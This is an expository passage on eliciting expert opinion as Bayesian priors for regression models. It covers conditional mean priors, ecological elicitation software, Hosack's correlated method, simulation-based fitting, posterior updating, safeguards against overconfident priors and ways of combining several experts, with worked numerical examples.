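Logistic regression covers outcomes with two categories, and Elfadaly and Garthwaite's *On Quantifying Expert Opinion about Multinomial Models that Contain Covariates* (2020) deals with three or more. The most common category serves as a baseline, and the expert compares each of the others with it by dividing a bar into two parts. If he thinks a category is a quarter as common as the baseline, the median of the log ratio is log 0.25, or −1.39, and the prior for these log ratios is multivariate normal. He can divide each bar however he likes, because the formulas ensure that the probabilities of all the categories add up to one. As with the curves, he then gives quartiles for each ratio, assuming that his medians for the earlier ones were right. In the 1980 method, he would assume upper quartiles instead, but several high ratios in a row could leave almost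 no probability for some categories that he considers quite likely. To find the correlations, he assumes that one ratio is at its lower quartile and gives new medians for the rest, so a correlation can be negative as well as positive. For regression, the program repeats the questions with the factors at other values. Elfadaly and Garthwaite tried the method with an expert in Malta, who gave his opinion on the potential cost of a new drug.

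## Other ways to question experts and fit the prior

In a PEGS interview, the expert often has to say how one opinion would change if another turned out to be right. In 1996 Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson avoided these questions by assuming that an expert's opinions about well-separated design points are independent. Several later programs make the same assumption, while Hosack's 2023 method relaxes it with questions that are easier to answer. In more recent methods, a computer searches for a prior that reproduces whatever the expert said.

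### Conditional mean priors

In Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson's method, as Elfadaly describes it, the expert considers as many design points as the model has coefficients and gives her opinion about the average outcome at each one. If the outcome is presence or absence, the average is a proportion p, and a beta distribution with parameters s and f represents her opinion about it. Its density is proportional to pˢ⁻¹(1 − p)ᶠ⁻¹, and its mean is s/(s + f).

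Suppose the ecologist who studies the gliding marsupial replaces her curve with a single straight line on the log-odds scale. The model then has two coefficients, the log-odds of presence beside water (β₁) and the slope per kilometre (β₂), so she needs two design points.

| Distance from water | s | f | Mean | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.50 and 0.71 |
| 2 km | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.11 and 0.27 |

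Every pair of proportions, p₁ beside water and p₂ at 2 km, fits exactly one line:

β₁ = log(p₁/(1 − p₁))

β₂ = ½[log(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − β₁]

A distribution for the two proportions therefore determines a distribution for the two coefficients. Here β₁ has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.68, and β₂ has a mean of −1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.56. Although the proportions are independent, the coefficients have a correlation of −0.61, because a line that starts higher has to fall more steeply to reach the same point at 2 km.

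The prior also has a simple interpretation as data. The joint density of the two proportions is proportional to p₁⁵(1 − p₁)³ × p₂(1 − p₂)⁷. Changing from proportions to log-odds multiplies this by p(1 − p) for each point, so the density of β is proportional to

p₁⁶(1 − p₁)⁴ × p₂²(1 − p₂)⁸

with p₁ and p₂ now calculated from β. This is exactly the likelihood from a survey that found the animal at 6 of 10 sites beside water and at 2 of 10 sites 2 km away. Bedrick and his co-authors call such imaginary results "prior observations". A statistician can add the 20 imaginary sites to the real ones and run an ordinary logistic regression. The ecologist can also use them to check her answers, by asking herself whether her experience is really worth ten surveyed sites at each distance.

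The match is exact only for the log-odds link. Greenland and Christensen (2001) note in *Data augmentation priors for Bayesian and semi-Bayes analyses* that, for other generalized linear models, the formulas' accuracy depends on two approximations.

The independence assumption is the weak point. If the ecologist learned that the animal lived at 75% of the sites beside water, she would probably expect to find more of them at 2 km too. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two log-odds, the standard deviation of the slope would be 0.40 instead of 0.56, so assuming independence makes her look less sure of the slope than she is. The error grows as the points get closer. If her two points were half a kilometre apart and she was as unsure about each as before, the assumption would give the slope a standard deviation of 2.2 per kilometre. Bedrick and his co-authors therefore recommend points that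 are well spread out but within the range the expert expects to see.

The method also uses only as many design points as there are coefficients, so the expert gives no extra answers that could reveal a mistake. For normal and gamma outcomes, Bedrick and his co-authors assumed that the statistician already knew the extra variance parameter.

Joseph Ibrahim, Purushottam Laud and Ming-Hui Chen developed an approach that asks even less of the expert. She predicts the outcome at each planned design point and gives one number between 0 and 1 for how much weight her predictions deserve relative to the real data. Hosack points out that in one version, the settings of the factors alone determine how her opinions about different design points are related, so she can't express her own view of that relationship.

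### Curves, maps and questionnaires in ecology

Researchers in Australia developed several programs for questioning ecologists in the 2000s. Mary Kynn's ELICITOR, an add-on to WinBUGS, handles logistic regressions that model the presence of endangered species. The expert first imagines a site where every factor is at its optimum, then considers changes in one factor at a time. Kynn argued that this is easier than keeping a list of settings in mind, because people can think of "everything is optimal" as a single condition.

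To express her uncertainty, the expert gives a range and then the probability that it contains the true value, using pictures such as a probability wheel. Elfadaly objects that nobody seems to have tested this procedure properly. The experiments of Seaver and colleagues support it only indirectly, because the experimenters chose the values.

ELICITOR also treats all the coefficients as independent, even those that belong to the same curve. In the two-point example, dropping the correlation of −0.61 would widen the 50% interval for the proportion at 2 km from 0.11–0.27 to about 0.08–0.33. The prior would then no longer match the opinion the ecologist gave directly about 2 km.

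Robert Denham and Kerrie Mengersen designed a program in 2007 for field ecologists, who may know where a species lives without being able to say how each environmental factor affects it. The expert clicks on a place on a map, and the program looks up the conditions there. It draws a beta curve for the probability that the species is present there, and she adjusts the median and the 5% and 95% quantiles until the curve matches her opinion. Once she has done this for enough places, the program fits a logistic regression to her answers and graphs how the predicted probability changes with each factor. She can revise either the map or the graphs, and the program updates the other.

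Denham and Mengersen tried this approach on two problems. In the first, experts gave opinions about median house prices in an Australian city, which the model predicted from distance to the city centre and distance to the river. According to Elfadaly, the priors were consistent with actual prices, and all the experts preferred the combination of map and graphs to a map alone or the standard questions. In the second, two experts described where the brush-tailed rock-wallaby lives in Queensland, using terrain, moisture, aspect (the direction a slope faces) and rock type. Their priors were informative enough to change the conclusions noticeably compared with a flat prior.

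A map reminds experts of things that an abstract list of conditions would not, but the model may leave some of them out. If an expert remembers a colony that survives because there are no foxes nearby, she may give that place a high probability, and the regression will attribute this to its slope or rock type. Denham and Mengersen also wrote separate software for each of their two problems, so nobody could simply use it for a third.

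Elicitator is a general program based on this idea. In *Expert elicitation and its interface with technology*, Low Choy, James and Mengersen (2009) explain that the expert estimates the probability of presence at a series of sites, and the program then runs a regression on her estimates as if they were data. At each site she gives her single most likely value and, in the version Elfadaly reviews, the ends of a 50% and a 95% interval. The program fits a beta distribution to these answers and correctly treats the most likely value as its peak, not its median.

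Unlike the method of Bedrick and his co-authors, Elicitator lets the expert describe more sites than the model has coefficients. Errors in individual answers can then average out, and the usual regression diagnostics show which sites do not fit with the rest. But the regression counts each site as new evidence. Suppose the ecologist's opinion about each site is worth ten observations, as in the example. If she described four sites at each distance instead of one and gave the same answers for all four, the standard error of the slope would fall from 0.51 to 0.26, although she would know no more than before. The program uses these standard errors as the prior standard deviations and again assumes the coefficients are independent.

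O'Leary, Choy and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of three expert elicitation methods for logistic regression*, tried three approaches with two rock-wallaby experts: the map program, Kynn's graphical program and a questionnaire that asked directly about the effect of each factor. For the questionnaire, the expert only had to say whether a factor raised, lowered or did not affect the chance that the animal was present. This was much quicker than the other two approaches, which took interviews of an hour or more.

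Low Choy and colleagues describe the methods' results as very different, while Elfadaly says that the priors differed substantially for one of the two experts. O'Leary and colleagues themselves report both similarities and differences, and recommend choosing a method according to the expert's statistical knowledge and map skills and the time and money available. Two experts are too few to rank the methods, but the differences fit Winkler's argument that an expert has no ready-made prior to report. They also mean that a statistician who uses only one method cannot tell how much of the prior comes from the method.

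Direct questions can work when the coefficient is something experts already discuss. *Elicitation by design in ecology* (Low Choy, O'Leary and Mengersen, 2009) describes a 1996 study in which Crome and colleagues asked 15 people for the quartiles of the percentage change in species counts after logging. The interviewers felt that people preferred questions about quartiles to bisection. Crome and colleagues then used the answers of a pessimistic conservationist, an indifferent lay person and an optimist from the logging industry to see whether the data would bring their differing opinions together.

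### Hosack's method

Geoffrey Hosack has written two R packages for generalized linear models. The older one, which *Indirect prior elicitation for generalised linear models with R package indirect* documents, assumes independent opinions at the design points, as Bedrick and his co-authors did. The expert gives an interval at each point, with or without a median, and the package fits a normal distribution on the scale of the link function. If m contains the centres of these distributions and V has their variances on its diagonal, the prior for β is normal with

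b = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹X′V⁻¹m

U = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹

This is weighted least squares, so an answer that the expert is sure about gets more weight, unlike in the 1980 method. But the formula for U has the same problem as Elicitator, because repeating every design point with the same answers would halve the variances. The package also calculates a number that the statistician can use to check whether design points are too close together for independence to be plausible. It was 4.3 for a well-spread set of three points and 34.4 for a set in which two nearly coincided.

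Hosack's 2023 method, available in the package eglm, drops the independence assumption. The expert first gives an unconditional credible interval for the average outcome in each scenario. The interviewer then asks her to suppose that the average in one scenario has a particular value, and she gives new medians for the others but no new intervals.

The ecologist doesn't need to say how much her interval narrows, because in a normal distribution the change in a median determines the correlation, and the correlation determines the narrowing. Suppose she gives 50% intervals of 0.5 to 0.7 beside water and 0.12 to 0.32 at 2 km. On the log-odds scale, these intervals correspond to standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.92. She then assumes that the true proportion beside water is 0.7, the top of her interval, and raises her median at 2 km from 0.20 to 0.25.

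Her supposition raises the log-odds beside water by 0.42, and her answer raises them at 2 km by 0.27. The correlation is the ratio of these changes multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations:

(0.27 ÷ 0.42) × (0.63 ÷ 0.92) = 0.44

The standard deviation at 2 km therefore falls from 0.92 to 0.92 × √(1 − 0.44²) = 0.82. Under the 1980 method, the expert would have had to estimate this decrease herself.

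The software can also show her which answers are consistent with her earlier ones. A correlation cannot exceed 1 in size, so after this supposition her new median at 2 km must lie between 0.12 and 0.32, the ends of her original interval.

Conservatism still affects the answers but does less damage. If the ecologist moved her median only half as far on the log-odds scale, the correlation would be 0.22 instead of 0.44, but her original intervals would stay the same. In the 1980 method, revising too little can also change the spreads.

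For n scenarios, the complete interview needs n(n − 1)/2 conditional medians, which is 10 for five scenarios and 45 for ten. Hosack lets the interviewer stop early and assume that further suppositions would make no difference. After one supposition, the expert has given only four conditional medians for five scenarios, or nine for ten. Stopping is reasonable if she says the later suppositions wouldn't change her opinion, but if she is just tired, the prior will leave out real connections. Cooney and White (2023) need fewer answers because they ask for the probability that two unknowns move in the same direction. According to Hosack, their method may not produce a valid correlation matrix when there are many unknowns.

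If the model has an unknown variance parameter, the expert supposes that the long-run average is known and gives two credible intervals for the average of a sample. The ratio of their widths determines the degrees of freedom, much as the tail ratio does in the 1980 method. With 50% and 90% intervals, the ratio is 2.44 for a normal distribution and 2.77 for a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, so this step again depends on the expert judging the tails accurately.

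The interview does not depend on the exact regression equation, so the statistician can later add an interaction or a squared term, or compare several models, without questioning the expert again. But if the model has fewer coefficients than the number of scenarios the expert considered, it cannot represent everything she said.

### Fitting the prior by simulation

All these methods rely on formulas for a particular type of model. A computer can do without such formulas by trying out priors until one reproduces the expert's answers:

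1. The statistician chooses a model and a family of priors but leaves the hyperparameters open.
2. The expert gives quantiles or probabilities for quantities she understands.
3. The program guesses the hyperparameters, draws many sets of coefficients from the resulting prior and simulates outcomes from each set.
4. It calculates the same quantiles or probabilities from the simulated outcomes and measures how far they are from the expert's answers.
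5. It changes the hyperparameters slightly to reduce the total discrepancy and returns to step 3, until it can find no further improvement.

For example, suppose an expert puts the quartiles of a yield at 20% and 28%, but outcomes simulated from the first guess at the prior have quartiles of 15% and 33%. The program would then try less uncertain priors. This also works for nonlinear models, as long as the computer can simulate from them.

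Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, ask for probabilities instead of quantiles. The expert divides the possible outcomes into ranges and says how likely each one is, and she can choose different ranges at different settings of the factors. Hartmann and colleagues treat her answers as imprecise measurements of the probabilities that the prior implies. Along with the hyperparameters, they estimate α, which is large when the prior reproduces her answers closely. If α is low, the family of priors, the model or the answers may be unsuitable.

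Hartmann and colleagues tested their program by simulating noisy expert answers from known priors for a yes-or-no outcome. With about 15 or more settings of the factors, the program recovered the uncertainty matrix accurately for models with up to five or six coefficients, where a prior for six has 27 hyperparameters. The simulated experts made random errors but were not overconfident or conservative, so the test shows that the fitting works when answers are free of those biases.

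Hartmann and colleagues also tried the method with five doctoral students in computer science, using a model of how boys grow. The students gave probabilities for six ranges of height at each of four ages, from birth to 17½ years. For comparison, they answered direct questions about the parameters. The table shows the results for one student, with standard deviations in brackets, next to values that Preece and Baines obtained in 1978 by fitting the model to data.

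| Parameter | Fitted to data | Prior from questions about heights | Prior from direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height (cm) | 174.6 | 174.5 (0.9) | 176.2 (10.3) |
| Height around the growth spurt (cm) | 162.9 | 162.8 (2.0) | 129.1 (5.8) |
| Age around the growth spurt (years) | 14.6 | 13.4 (0.1) | 12.5 (0.8) |
| Slower growth rate | 0.1 | 0.1 (below 0.4) | 1.2 (1.1) |
| Faster growth rate | 1.2 | 3.3 (0.5) | 1.2 (1.1) |

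Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the questions about heights worked better, and the best guesses for the two heights are indeed very close to the values from the data. But some of the standard deviations seem too small. The prior puts the age around the growth spurt at 13.4 years with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the value from the data is 12 standard deviations away. The faster growth rate is also more than four standard deviations off. Correcting such a prior would take a lot of data.

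All five students said they were more comfortable answering questions about heights and more confident that the resulting prior represented their beliefs. This supports the case for predictive questions. However, nearly everyone has some experience of how tall boys are, and a chemist may not be as familiar with a new process.

### When several priors fit the same answers

The growth example may have gone wrong because the student's uncertainty about a boy's height had two sources. Boys of the same age differ in height, and the student was also unsure of the average. A program given only the total uncertainty can attribute nearly all of it to differences between boys, which makes it look as if the student knows the average almost exactly.

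The fluoride chemist's prior shows how large this ambiguity can be. At 400 °C, with seven seconds of contact and 1% of each gas, his 50% interval for a single run was about 20% to 28%. The spread behind it was 31.3, made up of 7.6 for uncertainty about the average and 23.7 for random error. Swapping these two numbers would leave the single-run interval unchanged but widen the interval for the average yield from 22–26% to about 20.5–27.5%. The older methods include separate questions about repeated runs to resolve this ambiguity.

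With a yes-or-no outcome, a single probability says nothing at all about how sure the expert is. Hartmann and colleagues use a probit model, in which the proportion is Φ(β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the model has only a constant and its prior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the predicted probability is Φ(μ/√(1 + τ²)). Each of these priors predicts presence with a probability of 0.6:

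| μ | τ | 50% interval for the proportion of occupied sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | exactly 0.60 |
| 0.36 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0.11 to 0.998 |

An optimiser could return any of them with a perfect fit. More settings of the factors help because uncertainty about a slope affects the predictions more at some settings than at others, which is how the simulated test could recover the uncertainty matrix. The expert can also give an interval for the proportion itself, as the ecologist did.

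Hartmann and colleagues prove that their method finds the right hyperparameters as the expert divides the outcomes more and more finely, provided that no two sets of hyperparameters imply the same probabilities. Finer divisions do not help if this condition fails.

Florence Bockting, Stefan Radev and Paul Bürkner have developed simulation-based fitting further since 2024. Their method combines different kinds of answers, about both parameters and outcomes, by taking a weighted sum of the discrepancies. The additional questions can resolve an ambiguity if the expert can answer them. In 2025 they extended the method to priors without a fixed shape, using a normalizing flow, a flexible function that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. Such a prior can represent opinions that a normal distribution cannot, including strongly skewed ones, but the expert's answers leave more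 of it undetermined.

Bockting (2026), in *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation*, presents the method and elicito, a Python package that implements it. The package can run the search several times and plot the resulting priors side by side, and one example compares six runs. If the runs reproduce the expert's answers equally well but end with different priors, the answers do not determine a single prior. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence that the answers do determine one, because the runs might all have stopped at the same one of several possible priors. Either way, it makes sense to show the expert what the prior implies for a quantity she has not yet been asked about.

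### Why few people use these tools

Mikkola and colleagues consider the shortages of general methods, compatible software and success stories about equally important. Someone who writes a model in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian analysis, cannot start an expert interview for that model from within Stan. Without success stories, users don't ask for better tools and institutions don't pay for them.

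These problems reinforce one another, because an impressive application requires good software, and few people will pay for the software until they have seen such an application. Testing is also expensive, since a realistic trial needs real experts, who have to learn an unfamiliar system, and building a single model can take weeks or months. Mikkola and colleagues base this diagnosis partly on their contact with users of Stan and similar programs, and they acknowledge that not every part of it has direct support.

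The newer software deals with some of these complaints. Hosack's eglm covers many types of regression and lets the statistician change the model after the interview. Hartmann and colleagues built their questions into an extension of the SHELF interface and fitted the growth model in brms, an R package that works with Stan. Elicito is designed for even more kinds of models and comes with tutorials and automated tests. Its source code is public, so it should be easier for others to maintain than ELICITOR, which Elfadaly could no longer find online by 2012.

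The lack of success stories is harder to fix by programming. Bockting still lists complex, real-world case studies as future work, along with software that connects all the stages of elicitation. General software also does little to reduce the demands on the expert, who still has to make time for the interview and give answers good enough to be worth fitting.

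## What the prior does in a Bayesian analysis

After the interview, the statistician has values for b, U, w and ν, and uses Bayes' theorem to combine them with the data. The result depends as much on how sure the expert claimed to be as on her best guesses.

### Updating the prior

With the conjugate prior, the statistician only has to calculate new hyperparameters. Suppose a laboratory makes N runs. If y contains the outcomes and each row of X contains the settings for one run, the new best guesses are

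b* = (wU⁻¹ + X′X)⁻¹(wU⁻¹b + X′y)

Here X′X measures the information in the runs, and wU⁻¹ measures the information in the prior on the same scale. The degrees of freedom rise from ν to ν + N, and the other two hyperparameters become

w* = [νw + (y − Xb)′(I + XUX′/w)⁻¹(y − Xb)] ÷ (ν + N)

U* = w*(wU⁻¹ + X′X)⁻¹

The vector y − Xb contains the gaps between the outcomes and the expert's predictions. Large gaps raise w*, which widens the interval for every coefficient. Most generalized linear models have no such formulas, so the statistician simulates a large sample from the posterior, for example in WinBUGS.

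The arithmetic is easier to follow with one coefficient, a normal prior and a known error variance. The fluoride chemist's best guess for the first gas was 8.70 points of yield per percentage point of gas, with a scale of 3.61 (the square root of 13.04). Suppose the laboratory then makes three runs with 2% of the gas and three with 4%, keeping everything else fixed, and estimates a slope of 5.0. If σ² is 23.7, the standard error of that estimate is about 2.0.

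Each source counts in proportion to one over its variance, which is 0.077 for the prior and 0.25 for the data:

posterior mean = (0.077 × 8.70 + 0.25 × 5.0) ÷ (0.077 + 0.25) = 5.87

posterior standard deviation = 1 ÷ √(0.077 + 0.25) = 1.75

The next table shows what happens if the chemist gives the same best guess but states a different uncertainty. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight of the prior | Posterior |
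|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0% | 5.00 ± 2.00 |
| 7.22 | 7% | 5.26 ± 1.93 |
| 3.61 | 23% | 5.87 ± 1.75 |
| 1.805 | 55% | 7.04 ± 1.34 |

An overconfident expert who halves his standard deviation gives his opinion four times as much weight. His original prior contains as much information about the gas as 1.8 runs, and the narrower one as much as 7.3 runs, which is more runs than the laboratory made. The centre of the posterior moves from 5.87 to 7.04, and the posterior narrows, so the result looks more precise.

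More data would shrink the difference. If 60 runs had given the same estimate, the posterior means would be 5.11 and 5.40. But elicitation is mainly for problems where 60 runs would be impractical.

With several coefficients, data about one factor can change the opinion about another. All six runs were at the same temperature, so their slope contains no direct information about the effect of temperature. But the two effects have a correlation of −0.54 in the chemist's prior, so the lower estimate for the gas raises the best guess for temperature from 0.155 to 0.247 points per degree. Under the normal approximation, the probability that heating lowers the yield falls from 24% to 10%.

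This update is reasonable if the correlation represents the chemist's opinion. He had predicted a 16-point gain from a change that included more heat and more gas, so if the gas contributes less, the heat should contribute more. But the size of the correlation depends on which whole numbers he happened to choose at the design points.

### When an imperfect prior still helps

An expert's best guess can improve an estimate even though it is almost never exactly right. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) derive a formula for how wrong the guess can be and still help. They studied priors from language models, but the formula holds for priors from any source.

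In the simplest design, the factors are uncorrelated and scaled so that every coefficient has a standard error of σ/√N. The prior gives each coefficient a standard deviation of τ, and its best guess is wrong by d. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the average squared error of the posterior mean is

(σ⁴d² + Nσ²τ⁴) ÷ (σ² + Nτ²)²

The data alone give an average squared error of σ²/N. Comparing the two shows that the prior helps as long as

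N(d² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

If the error d is no more than 1.41 times the stated standard deviation, the left-hand side is zero or negative and the prior helps at every sample size. If d is larger, the prior helps only up to σ²/(d² − 2τ²) observations. The table below assumes σ = 1 and d = 0.5.

| Stated standard deviation τ | Prior helps up to | Squared error, N = 4 | Squared error, N = 20 | Squared error, N = 100 |
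|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 observations | 0.212 | 0.124 | 0.0285 |
| 0.3 | 14 observations | 0.153 | 0.053 | 0.0106 |
| 0.5 | Any number | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.0096 |
| 1 | Any number | 0.170 | 0.046 | 0.0098 |
| Data alone | | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.0100 |

The best value of τ is 0.5, the size of the actual error. An expert who states 1 loses some of the benefit but still does better than the data alone. An expert who states 0.15 does slightly better than the data alone with 4 observations, but with 20 her squared error is two and a half times that from the data alone. For estimating coefficients, then, a prior that is too wide is much safer than one that is too narrow.

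If an expert's errors are normally distributed and as large as she says, they fall within 1.41 of her stated standard deviations 84% of the time, so her prior usually helps, however much data arrive. The business students whose 50% intervals contained the truth 33% of the time made errors about 1.6 times as large as they claimed. Errors that large fall within 1.41 stated standard deviations only 63% of the time.

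Nobody can check the condition directly, because d depends on the true coefficient. The condition also covers only the error of the best estimate, so a narrow prior can improve the estimate in a small sample and still produce a credible interval that is much too short.

### Results from real applications

With real data, the statistician can test a prior by cross-validation. She sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest with and without the expert's prior, and compares how well each fit predicts the part she set aside. Garthwaite and colleagues used this approach in 2013 to examine the benefit of prior knowledge in their generalized linear models.

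In their 2006 study of rare and endangered animals in Queensland, *Quantifying expert opinion for modelling fauna habitat distributions*, Al-Awadhi and Garthwaite combined ecologists' priors with survey data by simulation. They used cross-validation to compare the results with those from other forms of prior and from stepwise logistic regression, which uses no expert opinion and adds or drops factors according to how well they fit the data. Cross-validation of this kind tests predictions for sites like those in the survey. It is a weaker test of whether the ecologists' intervals for the coefficients were the right width, since a prior with good best guesses can predict well even if its intervals are too narrow.

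In the English bowel cancer study, researchers had built a model of the paths that patients take through diagnosis and treatment, but no data source contained some of the probabilities it needed. Garthwaite and colleagues therefore questioned four medical experts in separate sessions. They obtained medians and quartiles for 34 quantities, such as how long people with symptoms wait before seeing a doctor, and used the curve-drawing software for two more. One of those two was the probability of chemotherapy after surgery, which depended on five factors, including the patient's age and the location of the tumour.

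Not all the interviews went well. One expert found it hard to put his judgement into numbers and changed the questions to ones he could answer from data he had, which made his answers difficult to use. Another said patients with rectal bleeding waited a median of seven days, and first gave a lower quartile of two days. The facilitator asked whether he would rather bet on less than two days or on two to seven. He chose two to seven and raised his lower quartile to three days, and he used such bets for later questions.

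The available checks were mostly reassuring. For one type of chemotherapy, two experts gave mid-range estimates of 13% and 16%. In the data, 11% to 22% of patients went without chemotherapy. An expert had estimated 10% for those under 75 and 40% for older patients. This second check was weak, because the expert's estimates agree with the data if anywhere from 3% to 40% of the patients were over 75.

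The study estimated that managing bowel cancer costs almost £1.1 billion a year, and indicated that raising the use of colonoscopy from 70% to 90% was potentially the most economically attractive way to improve outcomes. The results for many other options were too uncertain to rank them. These results reflect the uncertainty in the experts' answers, which would have been lost if the researchers had filled the gaps with single numbers.

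Gill and Walker (2005), in *Elicited Priors for Bayesian Model Specifications in Political Science Research*, combined survey data with the opinions of experts who disagreed, to study why some Nicaraguans trusted their courts to be fair. They used a logistic regression and 226 survey responses, and questioned two judges, three leaders of groups on the political right and six on the left. The experts estimated what percentage of people would trust the courts in each of 12 hypothetical cases, such as people of a given occupation, religion and ideology, so they did not have to think about coefficients.

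Each group of experts had its own prior. The table gives the best guess before the survey, followed by an arrow and the posterior mean. All coefficients are on the log-odds scale, and a negative number means less trust.

| Characteristic of the citizen | Judges | Left | Right | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the courts as political | −1.61 → −1.57 | −1.39 → −1.40 | −0.92 → −1.41 | −1.64 |
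| Left-wing (compared with right-wing) | 0.15 → −0.74 | −0.88 → −0.86 | −0.19 → −0.82 | −0.98 |
| White-collar worker (compared with student) | −0.05 → 0.59 | −0.30 → 0.44 | 0.21 → 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Catholic | −1.61 → −0.73 | 0.51 → −0.35 | −0.27 → −0.48 | −0.58 |

The experts disagreed most about Catholics, with best guesses 2.1 apart. After the survey, the three posterior means were within 0.4 of each other. Applying the one-coefficient formula to the result from the uniform prior gives −0.81 for the judges and −0.33 for the left, close to the values Gill and Walker obtained by simulation.

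Gill and Walker consider the results robust because no coefficient changed sign when they replaced the experts' priors with a uniform one. But the choice of prior affected which findings looked well supported. The 90% credible interval for Catholics excluded zero only under the judges' prior, and the interval for white-collar workers included zero only under the left's prior. Whether the interval for people in the political centre excluded zero also depended on the prior. A researcher who used only one group's prior would not have seen these differences.

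Gill and Walker add that, without expert opinion, the model would exaggerate the importance of some factors. This is true only if the experts were right to expect smaller effects, and the study has no independent evidence on that. The experts' uncertainty also came partly from a 1997 survey of 73 people, since Gill and Walker gave them intervals from that survey as a starting point and let them make adjustments. Most experts were strongly committed to their first answers.

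### Safeguards against a bad prior

The simplest check on the prior is to compare it with the data before combining the two. In the chemist's example, the best guess and the estimate are 3.7 points apart. If the prior is right, this gap has a standard deviation of √(3.61² + 2.0²) = 4.13, so the data are not surprising. But the check is weak when data are scarce. With the overconfident prior, the gap is only 1.37 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the prior were right.

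In a sensitivity analysis, the statistician repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors, as Gill and Walker did. She can also do this before the interview to decide which questions to spend the most time on. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes a quick version for models with many unknown inputs. The team gives each input a rough best estimate and a likely range, then moves one input at a time to each end of its range and reruns the model. Only the inputs that noticeably change the result need a full interview.

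If the statistician suspects that a prior is too strong, she can use a power prior, which, as Elfadaly explains, raises the prior density to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. For a normal prior, this divides the variance by a₀. With a₀ = 0.25, the standard deviation doubles, which would turn the overconfident chemist's 1.805 back into 3.61. Choosing a₀ is difficult. The expert can state how much confidence her predictions deserve, but an overconfident expert will probably overstate that too. The statistician can also give a₀ a prior distribution.

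A robust mixture automatically gives the expert's opinion less weight if the data contradict it. Suppose the statistician puts 80% of the probability on the overconfident prior, which has a standard deviation of 1.805, and 20% on a vague prior with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' theorem then updates these weights according to how well each prior predicted the data.

| Estimate from the six runs | Posterior mean, expert's prior alone | Weight left on the expert's prior in the mixture | Posterior mean, mixture |
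|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 7.04 | 86% | 6.78 |
| −2.0 | 3.90 | 1% | −1.53 |

If the runs suggest that the gas lowers the yield, the expert's opinion has almost no effect on the result under the mixture. But when the estimate is 5.0, the mixture hardly changes the result. It therefore protects against gross errors but does little about ordinary overconfidence. Gill and Walker also "contaminated" their priors with vague ones and found that even moderate proportions of the vague priors made little difference.

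Another option is to keep the expert's best guesses and use the data to decide how much weight to give them. Zou and Liu choose the prior standard deviation τ that makes the observed data most probable. For a single coefficient, τ² is then the squared gap between guess and estimate minus the squared standard error, or zero if that difference is negative. In the example, τ² = 3.7² − 2.0² = 9.69, so τ is 3.11 and the posterior is 6.08 ± 1.68. The result is the same whether or not the chemist was overconfident.

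One coefficient is too little to estimate τ reliably. If the runs had given 7.0 instead of 5.0, the estimate of τ would have been zero and the statistician would have trusted the expert's guess completely. With more coefficients, the estimate depends on how far all the guesses were from the data. In the simplest design, with at least five coefficients, a closely related method called James–Stein shrinkage has a smaller average squared error than estimates from the data alone, whatever the true coefficients are. Zou and Liu note that this guarantee doesn't extend to comparisons with other priors.

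The method discards the expert's statement of her uncertainty. In a regression prior, the statistician could keep more of it by using the data to choose a single multiplier for the matrix U. The correlations and the relative widths of the intervals would still come from the expert.

### Combining several experts

If several experts each give a prior, the statistician can average the distributions or multiply them. Suppose two chemists estimate the effect of the gas at 8.7 and 4.7, each with a standard deviation of 2. The combined best guess is 6.7 with either method, but the uncertainty differs.

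| Method | Standard deviation for these two chemists | Standard deviation if both had said 8.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the distributions | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Multiply the distributions | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Take the square root of each, then multiply | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Averaging the experts' priors gives a wider result when the experts disagree. Multiplying the priors treats each opinion as a separate set of data, so every additional expert narrows the result, even one who contradicts the rest. Taking square roots before multiplying stops this narrowing, but the result still doesn't reflect the disagreement.

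Zou and Liu prove that multiplying the experts' opinions is exactly right if their errors are independent and there was no other prior information. But chemists who trained at the same plant or read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each chemist's standard deviation of 2 is correct, but any two chemists' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Multiplying four such opinions gives a standard deviation of 1.0, while the actual error has a standard deviation of 1.84. The resulting 50% intervals will contain the truth only 29% of the time, or 19% with ten chemists. As the number of chemists grows without limit, the combined distribution narrows to a single value that still includes their shared error.

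Experts can also combine their beliefs through discussion instead of a formula. In the SHELF protocol, which Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, four to eight experts first write down their medians and quartiles privately. A facilitator then reveals the answers and asks the experts, who have a file of the relevant evidence, to explain their differences. Finally, the group agrees on a distribution that a "rational impartial observer" might hold after listening to the discussion. In *Expert elicitation*, Oakley offers an online version of the SHELF software for people who cannot meet in person.

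O'Hagan argues that a distribution from a formula does not represent anyone's beliefs, whereas a SHELF distribution at least represents those of this imaginary observer. In his experience, groups have never failed to agree on one. That may not be entirely good, because people seeking consensus can give in to a senior colleague or become overconfident. In a 2014 workshop, five experts considered how much the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 would change by 2035. The group gave a probability of 20% to a rise of more than 4%, although only one member had privately given less than 25%. O'Hagan reports that the experts had reasons for the lower figure, but concedes that nobody recorded them and that readers will rightly wonder about it.

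The Delphi method is a compromise in which experts never meet but answer anonymously over several rounds, seeing a summary of everyone's answers after each round. A formula then combines their final distributions.

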